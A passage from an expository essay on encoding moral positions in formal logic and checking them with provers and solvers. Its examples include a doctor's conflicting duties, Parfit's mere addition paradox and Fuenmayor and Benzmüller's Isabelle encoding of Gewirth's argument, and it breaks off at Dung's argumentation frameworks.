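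A second difficulty concerns the word "not". There are three ways to insert it into "Fred thinks it wrong to lie":

1. Fred does not think it wrong to lie.
2. Fred thinks it wrong not to lie.
3. Fred thinks it not wrong to lie.

"Fred disapproves of lying" can be negated in only two ways: Fred does not disapprove of lying, or he disapproves of not lying. Neither expresses the belief that lying is not wrong. Without a way to express that belief, a system could not represent a basic moral disagreement, in which one person thinks lying is wrong and another thinks it is not.

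In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder gives moral judgements extra structure. Thinking murder wrong becomes *being for blaming for murdering*, where "being for" stands for an attitude still to be identified. Thinking murder not wrong becomes being for *not* blaming for murdering. The two judgements clash because blaming and not blaming are inconsistent, much as two beliefs clash because their contents are inconsistent. To handle mixed sentences such as "murder is wrong or murder is fun", however, Schroeder had to explain factual beliefs in the same way, so believing that grass is green becomes being for proceeding as if it is. Woods finds the resulting theory clunky and thinks the objections to its rivals are inconclusive.

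Allan Gibbard's is the easiest of those rivals to imagine in a program. Gibbard pairs each possible state of the facts with a complete plan for what to do. If the only facts are whether the patient has a fever and the only plans are to treat or not to treat, there are four pairs. The judgement "The patient has a fever, and treating is the thing to do" rules out three of them. Two positions conflict if together they rule out every pair, which a model finder could check.

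Jørgensen's dilemma and the Frege-Geach problem are serious problems for theories of what moral language means, but they don't prevent anyone from encoding moral positions. The calculation can be the same whether OT represents a moral fact, a command's requirements or an attitude, but the significance of a contradiction differs. If moral claims are true or false, at least one claim in an inconsistent set is false. If they express attitudes, the person's attitudes clash, and how much that should trouble anyone is debatable. Woods remarks that even inconsistency among one's factual beliefs can be an acceptable consequence of having many beliefs and doubting some of them.

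### One word with two meanings

Encoding goes wrong when people use the same moral word differently. Suppose a surgeon and a psychiatrist are discussing the feverish patient. The surgeon uses "autonomy" to mean having one's expressed choices obeyed, while the psychiatrist uses it to mean deciding in accordance with one's lasting values. The surgeon says that treatment would violate the patient's autonomy but that saving a life justifies it. The psychiatrist says that treatment would not violate it, because the refusal comes from the fever and not from the patient's lasting values. If V stands for "treatment violates the patient's autonomy", the file contains V and ¬V, and a prover finds a contradiction. This contradiction comes from the two meanings of "autonomy", since the doctors agree about the fever, the refusal and what to do.

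The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Take a clear-headed patient who has told everyone for years that she wants every available treatment, and who refuses one today. Both doctors sign the statement "we ought to do what her autonomy requires". With A for "we do what her autonomy requires", each position is OA, and a model finder correctly reports that OA is consistent with itself. But the surgeon means that they must not treat her, and the psychiatrist that they must. The conflict appears only when somebody replaces A with two symbols and adds what each requires:

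- OA₁, where doing A₁ means not treating
- OA₂, where doing A₂ means treating

In standard deontic logic these yield O¬T and OT, and hence a contradiction.

Using two symbols everywhere does not always solve the problem, because people can also disagree about what autonomy really is. Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, asks how such a dispute can be more than two people talking past each other. A popular answer uses John Rawls's distinction between a shared concept, such as justice, and the rival conceptions that interpret it. Brun replies that some disputes are about the supposedly shared core itself. For example, theorists of freedom disagree about whether "free" takes one, two or three places, that is, whether a person is simply free, free from something, or free from something to do something. In a formal language, the encoder must fix the number of places before writing any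 sentences, and so takes a side in that dispute. Brun thinks less agreement is enough, because two people who start from the same ordinary usage and some of the same commitments can develop different concepts and still be arguing about the same thing.

The surgeon and the psychiatrist probably share such a starting point. If an encoder only gives them separate symbols, the formulas omit their dispute over what deserves respect. Asking both of them about both symbols helps. If the psychiatrist accepts OA₂ and rejects OA₁, while the surgeon does the reverse, they have a real disagreement and the formulas express it.

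Words like "cruel" and "selfish" cause a related problem because they combine evaluation with description. Philosophers call such concepts thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a selfish act must involve putting oneself ahead of others as well as being bad. Suppose the physician says that forcing treatment on a clear-headed patient would be cruel, and the sister says that letting her die would be cruel. An encoder who adds "whatever is cruel is forbidden" gets both O¬T and OT. That conflict may be false, because each of them might admit that both options are cruel in a way. An encoder who instead defines "cruel" as "knowingly causes suffering", with no link to O, loses the physician's objection, so a program finds nothing that opposes the sister's demand for treatment.

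Many philosophers, following John McDowell, doubt that anyone could state in purely descriptive terms what all cruel acts have in common. Someone encoding a moral argument can leave "cruel" undefined and ask people to apply it case by case. The prover can still draw consequences from their answers, but it can't help them decide whether an act is cruel, which is the hardest judgement.

### Reasons that change sides

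According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers believe that a thick concept can count for an act in one context and against it in another. Jonathan Dancy holds this about moral reasons in general. His position, moral particularism, is that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. Particularism rests on the holism of reasons, the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

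Dancy thinks moral reasons behave in the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is normally considerate and good, but not when that person is a torturer at work. A promise to do something is normally a reason to do it, but it is less clear what follows from a promise not to keep one's next three promises. A similar example is easy to construct for refusals. If a patient warns her doctor that she will start refusing everything when her fever rises, and that this will be the sign that she needs the medicine, then her refusal counts in favour of treating her.

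The crude principle R → O¬T is easy to attack because it makes refusal decisive whatever else is true. Philosophers call such principles absolute. W. D. Ross proposed a weaker kind, now called contributory, on which a promise or a refusal always counts in one direction but other considerations may outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as a generalist about these partial duties and a particularist about what one ought to do overall. Dancy's examples count against the partial duties too, because the usual reason is missing or reversed rather than outweighed.

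Generalists can answer by adding conditions. A promise gives a reason if it was not a promise to do something immoral, was not made under duress, and so on until nobody can think of another exception. Dancy objects that the finished list guarantees that it contains a reason, but is not itself the reason. The absence of duress, for example, is a condition for a promise to give a reason, not a reason to keep the promise. In the repaired principle about the patient, (R ∧ C) → O¬T, her refusal (R) is a reason not to treat her and her competence (C) is a condition for its being one, but the formula does not distinguish these roles. A prover can derive the right verdict from the formula, but a program that based its explanation on the formula alone would misidentify the reason.

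Other replies keep some principles intact. In *Ethics without reasons?* (2007), Crisp argues that it is hard to see how some considerations, such as the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, could ever count against an act in one case and for it in another. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), John Horty treats principles as default rules, which supply reasons unless something in the case undercuts them. Reasons can then vary from case to case, as holism requires, while the rules that supply them stay general.

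Another, simpler answer is that a program checking someone's moral position needs only the views that person holds. These form a finite list, and the program can find a contradiction in it even if no finite list captures all of morality. Particularists don't object to this kind of check. Dancy himself understands consistency as not holding beliefs that can't all be true together.

Particularism greatly reduces what a consistency check can find. Suppose a particularist doctor rules that one delirious patient's refusal is binding and another's is not. Without a general principle connecting the patients, a prover will find no contradiction between the two verdicts. Everyone in the debate agrees that the patients must differ in some relevant way, but they disagree about whether the doctor has to be able to name the difference.

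### Encoding less, or encoding form

Harry Gensler built a system on roughly that area of agreement. His formal ethics, which he developed most fully in a 1996 book, encodes consistency requirements that most ethical theories share and leaves the content of morality open. It adds four axioms to those of ordinary logic. In plain words, they are to practise what you preach, evaluate similar cases similarly, be consistent, and take the means necessary to your ends.

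Gensler wrote his rules as bans on combinations because a rule like "If you believe you ought to do A, do A" would require a fanatic to act on a horrible belief. If the rule is instead "Don't combine believing that you ought to do A with failing to act on it", the fanatic can comply by giving up the belief. The system also needs special notation, because it deals with beliefs and commands as well as duties. Gensler took the command as basic and applied "ought" to it, so "you ought to use an ashtray" contains the command "use an ashtray!" rather than a description of someone using one.

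For the doctor with two delirious patients, the axiom about similar cases requires the same verdict on two acts that share all their universal properties, which are those one can state without evaluative words, proper names or words like "I". Since no two real patients are exactly alike, the axiom constrains judgements mostly through imagined cases, such as one in which doctor and patient change places. It doesn't determine which differences between patients matter. Being done by someone of a certain skin colour is also a universal property, and Gensler offers no definition of moral relevance that would exclude it. His system encodes very few values and so avoids most of the objections to encoding them, but a doctor who ignores every patient's refusal, and would accept the same treatment as a patient, can satisfy all four axioms.

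Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, try to get substantive principles from form alone. They start from the idea that an action always has reasons, so that it has the form C ⇒ A: "if reasons C apply, do A". Reasons that justify an act for one person justify it for anyone to whom they apply. From this they derive a test of generalisation. With B for "the agent a can rationally believe that" and Poss for "it is physically possible that", a plan passes only if

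B Poss( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ).

In words, the agent must be able to believe that they could still act on these reasons if everyone who had them did so too. Someone who steals a watch because they want one and can get away with it fails the test. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would lock up the watches and nobody would get away with it.

Hooker and Kim's second principle forbids interfering with other people's coherent plans. The third requires choosing the most useful of the plans that pass the first two tests. These principles give fairly clear answers about the patient who refuses treatment. If severe confusion leaves the refusal without a coherent rationale, overriding it does not violate autonomy. Forcing treatment on a clear-headed patient does interfere with a plan, and no benefit can justify it, because benefit counts only among plans that have already passed.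 The sister, who thinks saving a life comes first, would object to that order. Hooker and Kim argue for it, but their argument relies on more than neutral logic.

The result also depends heavily on how the encoder describes an action. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss on time. "Use the siren when heavy traffic makes me late for my boss" passes the test, because that situation is rare. "Use the siren whenever it is really important to be on time" fails, because the city would crack down. They require the most general description that is still true to the agent's reasoning. But to apply this rule, the encoder has to know whether the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children from day care.

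### One case, two encodings

Hooker and Kim developed their principles partly in response to a system by Michael and Susan Anderson, and the two teams encoded the same case. A patient doesn't want to take a medicine at the prescribed time. Taking it would make the patient a little more comfortable, and skipping it does no harm. Should the machine notify a supervisor? The Andersons relied on ethicists' judgements to score each option for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy:

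| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

They concluded that the machine should not notify. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying does not violate autonomy, because a phone call to the supervisor interferes with nothing the patient plans to do. The patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but Hooker and Kim do not count that preference as a plan. Since notifying is also slightly more beneficial, their principles favour it. If notifying led to a loss of privileges, the principles would require the patient's informed consent in advance.

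Both teams were careful and made no logical mistakes. They disagree about what "autonomy" means, and that determines the verdict before any program runs. Hooker and Kim say that they have eliminated moral intuition and left people to judge only matters of fact. That claim seems too strong, since a critic could reasonably answer that respecting people includes respecting what they want others to know about them. In the previous section's example from data protection law, the choice of logic similarly determined what the company ought to do. This objection is the hardest to answer from inside the formal system, because a prover can only check the formulas it is given.

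Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, accept that every formalisation is an interpretation and use automated provers to help develop it. The interpreter first writes a rough formalisation of an argument. Provers and model finders then check whether the conclusion follows, whether the premises are consistent, and whether any premise is unnecessary or assumes the conclusion. The interpreter revises the formulas, adds missing premises and runs the tools again. Formulas that prove useful in several arguments become meaning postulates, which are axioms that record how the speakers use their words. The interpreter can also revise the underlying logic.

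Their main example is an argument for the existence of God by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. In the first version, the provers confirmed some of the intermediate conclusions, but the model finder Nitpick found a situation in which all the premises were true and the main conclusion was false. The argument became valid in the second of seven series of revisions, so anyone who stopped after the first would have judged Lowe's argument invalid. The remaining five simplified the argument and made it philosophically more satisfying. During the revisions, the researchers also replaced their original modal logic with a weaker one.

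Fuenmayor and Benzmüller choose among candidate formulas using two criteria from Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A good formalisation should not make intuitively bad arguments valid, and it should make as many intuitively good ones valid as possible. R → O¬T is a poor translation of the autonomy principle by the first criterion, because it validates the step from a delirious refusal to a duty not to treat. The criteria work well for a single author whose sense of a good argument is fairly stable. In a moral dispute, the two sides often disagree about which arguments are good, and an encoder who relies on personal intuitions will translate one side better than the other, so each side's formulas need to be tested against the inferences that side accepts.

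Interpreters using the method also assume that arguments are valid and that they support or attack one another as their authors intended, and set aside formulas that don't fit. This charity is reasonable when the aim is to understand someone, but it means that a conflict between two positions may come from the interpreter. If the surgeon and the psychiatrist believe they disagree about the feverish patient, a charitable interpreter will look for postulates about autonomy that make V and ¬V a real contradiction, and may well find some. The doctors can then read the postulates and say whether that is what they meant. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller hope to automate more of the process, and others now use language models to write the formulas, which introduces other errors. The surgeon would still have to judge whether a postulate captures the intended meaning of "autonomy".

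## How a prover finds contradictions in a moral position

Once the doctor has read and accepted every formula for the patient's case, a program can look for a contradiction. The doctor won't learn much by checking only whether the whole file is inconsistent, because the inconsistency could have several causes. Two duties may clash, two nurses may have given conflicting reports, or somebody may have included a duty that nobody could fulfil even on its own. The doctor can distinguish these faults by asking three narrower questions.

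### Three questions for a solver

The test needs no operator for obligation. As in the theory of joint obedience, a formula for each duty describes what happens if the doctor fulfils it. P stands for the facts, and D₁ and D₂ for the duties:

- P: R ∧ N (the patient refuses the treatment and needs it)
- D₁: R → ¬T (if the patient refuses, the doctor does not treat)
- D₂: N → T (if the patient needs the treatment, the doctor treats)

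A set of formulas is satisfiable if some way of making the letters true or false makes all the formulas true. The duties conflict if a solver gives these three answers:

1. P ∧ D₁ is satisfiable.
2. P ∧ D₂ is satisfiable.
3. P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ is not satisfiable.

P makes R and N true, so only T is open. Making T false satisfies P and D₁, and making it true satisfies P and D₂. With all three formulas, R and D₁ force T to be false, while N and D₂ force it to be true, so the solver reports that no solution exists. Solvers handle much larger files similarly, following forced values as far as possible, guessing when nothing is forced, and going back if a guess fails. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used the same three questions to screen moral dilemmas taken from novels.

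The first two answers show that the doctor could fulfill each duty on its own. If the hospital has run out of the medicine, P also contains ¬T, and P ∧ D₂ has no solution. The doctor then cannot fulfill D₂, whether or not the patient refuses. If P contains both nurses' reports, one that the patient is lucid and one that the patient is not, none of the three questions has a solution, because the facts contradict each other. When the temperature chart arrives at noon, D₁ becomes (R ∧ C) → ¬T and P gains ¬C. P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ then has a solution, which is to treat.

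The test's three questions have the same answers for the woman with two appointments at seven and for Williams's foxhunter. Repeating the last question without the accidental facts in P, much as in Marcus's test, distinguishes the two cases. The woman's promises are then satisfiable, but the foxhunter's duties still are not, because foxhunting is a blood sport by definition.

Real rule sets contain more than two duties. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that teams of ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers used on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots and drones that look for diseased trees. One rule requires a robot to start dressing a patient within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open. The exception protects privacy but causes a problem when a claustrophobic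 patient insists on open curtains. The teams found 62 problems, not all of them conflicts, because the tool also checks for redundant rules, gaps, and rules so strict that the system can't do its job. Feng and colleagues criticise an earlier tool for comparing rules only two at a time, which misses any conflict that takes three rules to produce.

### The smallest groups that clash

Once a solver has found a long file inconsistent, somebody has to find out which claims are responsible. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of claims that cannot all be true together, although they could be if any one of them were removed. Kabir and Meel (2025), in *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, illustrate the idea with four abstract formulas, which can also describe a bad afternoon for the doctor:

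- T: the doctor treats the patient this afternoon.
- ¬T: the doctor does not treat the patient this afternoon.
- K: the doctor keeps a promise to sit with somebody else this afternoon.
- ¬(T ∧ K): the doctor has no time to do both.

Five subsets of this list are unsatisfiable, but only two are minimal: {T, ¬T} and {T, K, ¬(T ∧ K)}. In the second, any two of the claims are compatible, but all three together are not. A program that compared claims only in pairs would therefore find the contradiction about treatment but miss the one involving the promise.

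A repair has to remove at least one claim from each minimal group. Three repairs do this without removing more than necessary: dropping T, dropping both ¬T and K, or dropping both ¬T and ¬(T ∧ K). Dropping T takes the fewest deletions because T belongs to both groups, but that is not a moral reason to leave the patient untreated. A claim that belongs to many groups may be mistaken, or it may just be important enough to conflict with other claims. The solver identifies the groups, but choosing which claim to give up requires a further rule or judgement.

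The simplest way to find a minimal group is deletion. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a version that keeps the facts fixed and removes the other constraints one at a time. The program puts a constraint back only if the remaining constraints are satisfiable without it. For the doctor's four claims, with none of them fixed, the result depends on which claim the program removes first. If it removes K first, T and ¬T still contradict each other, so K stays out. ¬(T ∧ K) stays out for the same reason, and the program reports the conflict about treatment. If it removes ¬T first, the other three claims still conflict, and it reports the problem with the promise instead. Keeping the facts fixed also affects the result, because the program can then never trace the contradiction to a false report that the patient refused.

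Listing every minimal group avoids the dependence on order, but there may be far too many. Suppose a doctor has promised an hour to each of twenty patients and has only nine hours. The doctor can keep any nine promises but no more, so every set of ten is a minimal group, and there are 184,756 such sets. Reporting that the doctor is eleven hours short would be much more helpful than listing them all.

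### Four claims about populations

Philosophers have a well-known clash of this kind in Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, which Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded in Isabelle/HOL. In population A, everybody has an excellent life. Population A+ contains an equally large and equally fortunate group, plus some extra people whose lives are worth living but less good. Population B is as large as A+, and everybody in it has the same quality of life, slightly above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Four claims about them all seem plausible:

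- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- B is better than A+, because it is more equal and has a higher average.
- Betterness is transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

If people reject the claim that A is better than B, repeating the argument can lead them to conclude that some enormous population whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better than A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

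In a passage quoted in *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018), Parfit claims that the three comparisons "imply contradictions" and that one of them must be rejected. A prover derived a contradiction from the comparisons together with transitivity, but Nitpick found a model of the comparisons alone, with three possible worlds, so they are consistent without transitivity. Any three of the four claims are compatible, so the four form a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Classical utilitarians, who look only at total wellbeing, reject the claim that A is better than B. Larry Temkin and others reject transitivity.

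Parent and Benzmüller used the programs to look for a less drastic way to remove the contradiction. Their encoding ranks possible worlds by betterness, and "A is at least as good as B" means that A is permitted given that A or B holds. They found that the three comparisons are consistent if full transitivity of the ranking is replaced by the weaker requirement that no chain of better and better worlds returns to its start. Another weakened form of transitivity, the interval order condition, did not remove the contradiction.

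This escape seems less attractive because it means strict betterness between populations is not transitive, even if the ranking of worlds is. Anyone who accepts all three comparisons holds that A is better than B and B is better than A+, but denies that A is better than A+. Most people found this failure of transitivity hard to accept in Temkin's proposal. The programs did make the options easy to test, since each variation took one changed line and a new query.

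### Gewirth's argument in numbered steps

Provers can also check a long argument for a single conclusion. The most ambitious attempt in ethics is the second LogiKEy case study, which encodes Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights. The argument concludes with the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires all agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and wellbeing as well as their own. Gewirth's argument suits a prover because he claimed that agents who deny this principle contradict themselves.

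The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows. Each agent is supposed to go through it in the first person:

1. I act for some purpose E that I have freely chosen.
2. So I regard E as good.
3. I need freedom and wellbeing to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and wellbeing are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to freedom and wellbeing, and other people ought not to interfere with them.
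6. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so every such agent has the same right.

"Good" in step 2 only means worth achieving by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards burglary as good in this sense. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through unforced choice. Wellbeing covers whatever successful action generally requires, including life, health, education and income. Step 5 is a claim in the agent's own interest. The argument becomes moral only at step 6, when the agent has to grant the same right to others.

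Gewirth hoped to avoid the usual objection that no "ought" follows from an "is". He asks what agents must accept from their own point of view, given the value they already place on their purposes, instead of deriving rights from the fact that people need things. Strictly, the conclusion is that every rational agent must hold that all agents have these rights, not that all agents have them.

### The encoding and its checks

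Ordinary deontic logic is too weak to express this argument, which also involves possibility, purposes in general and the word "I". In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) therefore combined several logics inside higher-order logic. They took obligation and possibility from Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic and added quantifiers so that formulas could generalise over people, purposes and properties.

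They handled the word "I" with David Kaplan's logic of expressions whose reference depends on who is speaking. A sentence in this logic is true or false relative to a context, which they reduced to a speaker and a world. Kaplan calls a sentence valid if it is true in every context in which somebody could use it. "I am speaking now" is valid because it is true whenever anybody says it, even though the speaker could have kept quiet. This notion of validity suits Gewirth because he wanted a conclusion that all agents must accept from their own standpoint.

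Before encoding the argument, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked whether the combined logic makes everything that happens obligatory, as a badly designed deontic logic can. Nitpick found a counterexample to the formula P → OP, which shows that this logic does not.

They then added Gewirth's concepts as axioms, using Nitpick to confirm that the growing set remained consistent. A model with one world was enough until they added that a person can have freedom and wellbeing but can also lack them, because one world can't represent both possibilities. The final axioms have a model with one context, one individual and two worlds. That model proves the axioms consistent, but it is very small for a theory about how people should treat each other, since it has no second person whose freedom could conflict with the first's.

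Automated provers found the small steps of the derivation and suggested some of the intermediate ones, and Isabelle can check the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) published *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* in October 2018 and added a stronger result in April 2019, according to the project's archive entry. The weaker theorem is that every agent can correctly claim "I have a right to my freedom and wellbeing". Agents who cared only about their own rights could accept it. The stronger theorem, which is the one with moral content, is that from every agent's standpoint, all agents have this right.

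### What the prover needed besides Gewirth's premises

The argument was not valid as Gewirth stated it. To complete the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added these premises:

- **Agency is essential.** Anyone who is an agent from one standpoint is an agent from every standpoint.
- **Seeking the good.** If something is possible, and I must regard it as good simply because of what it is, then it ought to be the case.
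- **"Ought" implies "ought to can".** If something ought to be the case, then it also ought to be possible. Gewirth's text supports this reading, although philosophers usually cite the simpler principle that "ought" implies "can".
- **Interference.** Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not actually possible.

The disputed part of the argument follows from these premises. My freedom and wellbeing are good for me by their nature, so they ought to be the case. They therefore ought to be possible, which means that nobody ought to interfere with them. By the encoding's definition of a right, I then have a right to them.

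Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the problems they repaired minor, which seems too generous in the case of interference. Successful interference plausibly makes something impossible, but their axiom also includes the converse, that if something is impossible, somebody is interfering with it. So if an incurable illness that nobody caused makes a person's wellbeing impossible, the axiom implies that somebody is interfering with that wellbeing. The proof relies on the equivalence to replace "it is possible for me to have freedom and wellbeing" with "nobody interferes with my freedom and wellbeing" inside an obligation. A better account of interference might give the same theorem, but someone would have to write it and run the proof again.

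They were more careful with the premise about seeking the good, which applies only to things an agent must value by definition. They describe it as the weakest sufficient premise they could find. If it applied to everything an agent values, the burglar's purposes would become obligatory too.

### The step from needing to having a right

Most critics of Gewirth attack the step from 4 to 5. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something does not give anyone a right to it. He argued that claims to rights make sense only in societies with rules that establish them. Beyleveld's book-length defence of Gewirth, *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, devotes three chapters to objections to this stage of the argument and only one each to the stages before and after it.

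Gewirth's supporters reply with an indirect proof, which Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) sets out for students. Suppose I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and wellbeing alone. Then others may take them away, so I may be without them. This contradicts what I have already accepted, that I must have them. In *A Brief Rejoinder* (1985), Gewirth also argued that claims to rights rest on the needs of action, and that people in every kind of society, not just modern individualistic ones, want to achieve their purposes.

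The reply works only if "must" and "may" are used in the same sense. But "I must have freedom" means that I need freedom to succeed at anything, while "I may be without freedom" means that no norm forbids taking it away. A politician who must win an election to have any career can admit, without contradiction, that the voters may choose someone else. Gewirth would answer that freedom, unlike a political career, is necessary for all action. This makes the need much greater, but it is not obvious why a greater need should impose a duty on other people.

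The reply also infers "they may" from "it is not the case that they ought to refrain". This step is always valid in standard deontic logic, which defines "permitted" as "not forbidden". But someone who recognises no norms would deny that others ought to refrain without granting them permission to do anything.

The encoded proof takes a different route and now depends mainly on the premise about seeking the good. MacIntyre could accept every step that Isabelle checked and still deny, without contradicting himself, that things I necessarily value ought to be the case. So the formal proof establishes that, on one reading, Gewirth's conclusion follows from a consistent set of premises. It leaves open whether those premises are true and whether, as Gewirth needed to show, agents are irrational to reject them. The work still advances the dispute, because critics can now identify the exact premise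 they reject. That should help address a complaint in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, a later defence of Gewirth, that even philosophers as able as MacIntyre and Bernard Williams misrepresented his argument.

*Safety without alignment* (2023) puts more trust in the proof. It argues that if Gewirth is right, his principle binds an artificial general intelligence as much as a human, because anything that acts for purposes and reasons well would have to accept it. But a machine could reason well and still reject the added premises, as MacIntyre could.

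*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) encodes Kant's ethics in Isabelle/HOL, representing the principle behind an action by the circumstances, the act and the goal. One application is an argument that lies are wrong because they require deception. Isabelle can check whether that conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether every lie deceives somebody.

### Testing the rules of moral reasoning

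A prover can also test the logic itself. In 2011, the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst described a robot that would choose its own logic for moral reasoning, and he called the field computational meta-ethics. The robot starts with a set of principles about obligation that Ernst Mally published in 1926, in the first system of deontic logic. Their consequences depend on how one understands "if … then", so the robot tries them with seven different background logics. Lokhorst gave it four test formulas:

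- A → OA: whatever is the case is obligatory. (undesirable)
- OA → A: whatever is obligatory is the case. (undesirable)
- O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB): if one of two things is obligatory, then one in particular is. (undesirable)
- OA → ¬O¬A: nothing is obligatory if its opposite is. (desirable)

For each formula, a theorem prover and a program that searches for countermodels run side by side until one of them succeeds. A proof shows that the formula follows from Mally's principles in the logic being tested, and a countermodel shows that it does not. The robot accepts a logic if none of the three undesirable formulas follows and the desirable one does. Some results came quickly, but the prover took several hours to find proofs of about a hundred lines for one logic with infinitely many degrees of truth. Of the seven logics, only KR passed. KR is a relevance logic, a type of logic in which "if A then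 B" normally requires A to have some bearing on B.

Critics have objected that this is mechanised meta-logic rather than meta-ethics. The programs determine which formulas follow from which principles, but Mally, his commentators and Lokhorst judged which formulas are desirable. In Lokhorst's defence, philosophers also test ethical theories by comparing their consequences with fixed judgements. But four formulas make a very small test, and the desirable one is axiom D, which everyone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas rejects.

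KR, the winning logic, has a problem that none of the four test formulas would have revealed. In KR, everything follows from a contradiction. Since KR passed the test for axiom D, OT and O¬T contradict each other in it. A robot that adopted KR and then accepted both of the doctor's duties to the clear-headed patient could therefore prove that it ought to burn the patient's records. Lokhorst presented the robot only as a proof of concept and suggested trying other logics and criteria.

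### When the search does not end

Running a prover and a countermodel finder together gives an answer for each of the formulas about the patient, but not for every formula of first-order logic. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every such formula, whether it is valid. A formula is valid exactly when its denial is inconsistent, so no program can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether it is consistent.

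Since a suitable search eventually exposes any inconsistent set, the trouble comes from consistent sets that have no finite model. Suppose a hospital adopts three rules about accountability:

- Everyone is accountable to somebody.
- Nobody is accountable to themselves.
- Anyone accountable to a person is also accountable to everybody that person is accountable to.

These rules are consistent, but satisfying them requires an endless chain of accountability. In a hospital with finitely many people, the chain would eventually return to somebody already on it, who would then be accountable to themselves. A prover will never find a contradiction in the rules, and a program that searches only finite models will never find a model, so both could run for years. A person can work out in a minute that the rules are consistent, and a better program might too, but no program can decide whether every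 such set of rules is consistent.

The mere addition paradox gave a similar result. The results above define the best worlds as those at least as good as every alternative. Another common definition requires only that no alternative be better. With this definition and a transitive ranking, the provers showed that the three comparisons contradict each other in models with up to seven worlds, but ran out of time on larger models. Parent and Benzmüller then proved by hand that no finite model exists, and that the claims can all be true only in a model with an endless series of better and better worlds, which Nitpick could never have found.

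Programs may also fail on problems that do have a small answer. Before adding Gewirth's premises, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used two model finders to check whether the axioms of their combined logic were consistent. Nunchaku reported no model, but Nitpick found one. Anyone using only Nunchaku might have wrongly suspected a contradiction. A real contradiction can also go unnoticed. According to Parent and Benzmüller, no one noticed an inconsistency in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God until the prover Leo-II found it in 2013.

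Gewirth's argument needed higher-order logic, which adds a further difficulty because, on its standard interpretation, no set of rules is enough to prove all its valid formulas. According to comments in the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried a weaker form of the interference axiom, valid only in Kaplan's sense, which would have let the theorem rest on a weaker assumption. The provers found no proof of Gewirth's conclusion from this axiom and the model finders found no counterexample, so the programs left open whether the conclusion follows.

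## Choosing between conflicting moral arguments

A prover can show the doctor that the morning's two duties conflict, and a solver can find the claims responsible, but neither gives a reason to drop one claim rather than another. Researchers in formal argumentation instead keep both arguments, record which arguments attack which, and work out which ones a reasonable person could accept together. The doctor does not have to delete anything, and the conflict no longer lets a program prove every other statement.

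### Attack and defence

The standard method comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung wanted to model the everyday rule that whoever has the last word wins. In his opening example, a man and a woman whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. He blames her government for not recognising his. She answers that his government doesn't recognise hers either. He then calls hers a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal to recognise it. If the argument stops there, he wins, because nobody has answered his last point.

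A Dung framework is a set of arguments together with a list of which argument attacks which. The content of the arguments plays no part in the calculation, which relies on these definitions:

- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set **defends** an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
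- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if it were any larger.
- The **grounded extension** is the result of starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever they defend, and repeating this until there is nothing to add.

A preferred extension is a complete position that someone could hold against all objections. The grounded extension contains only what is beyond dispute, given the arguments in the framework. Every framework has at least one preferred extension and exactly one grounded extension, though either may be empty.

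In the morning, the doctor has two arguments:

- *Refusal*: the patient refuses the treatment, so the doctor should not treat.
- *Need*: the patient needs the treatment to survive, so the doctor should treat.

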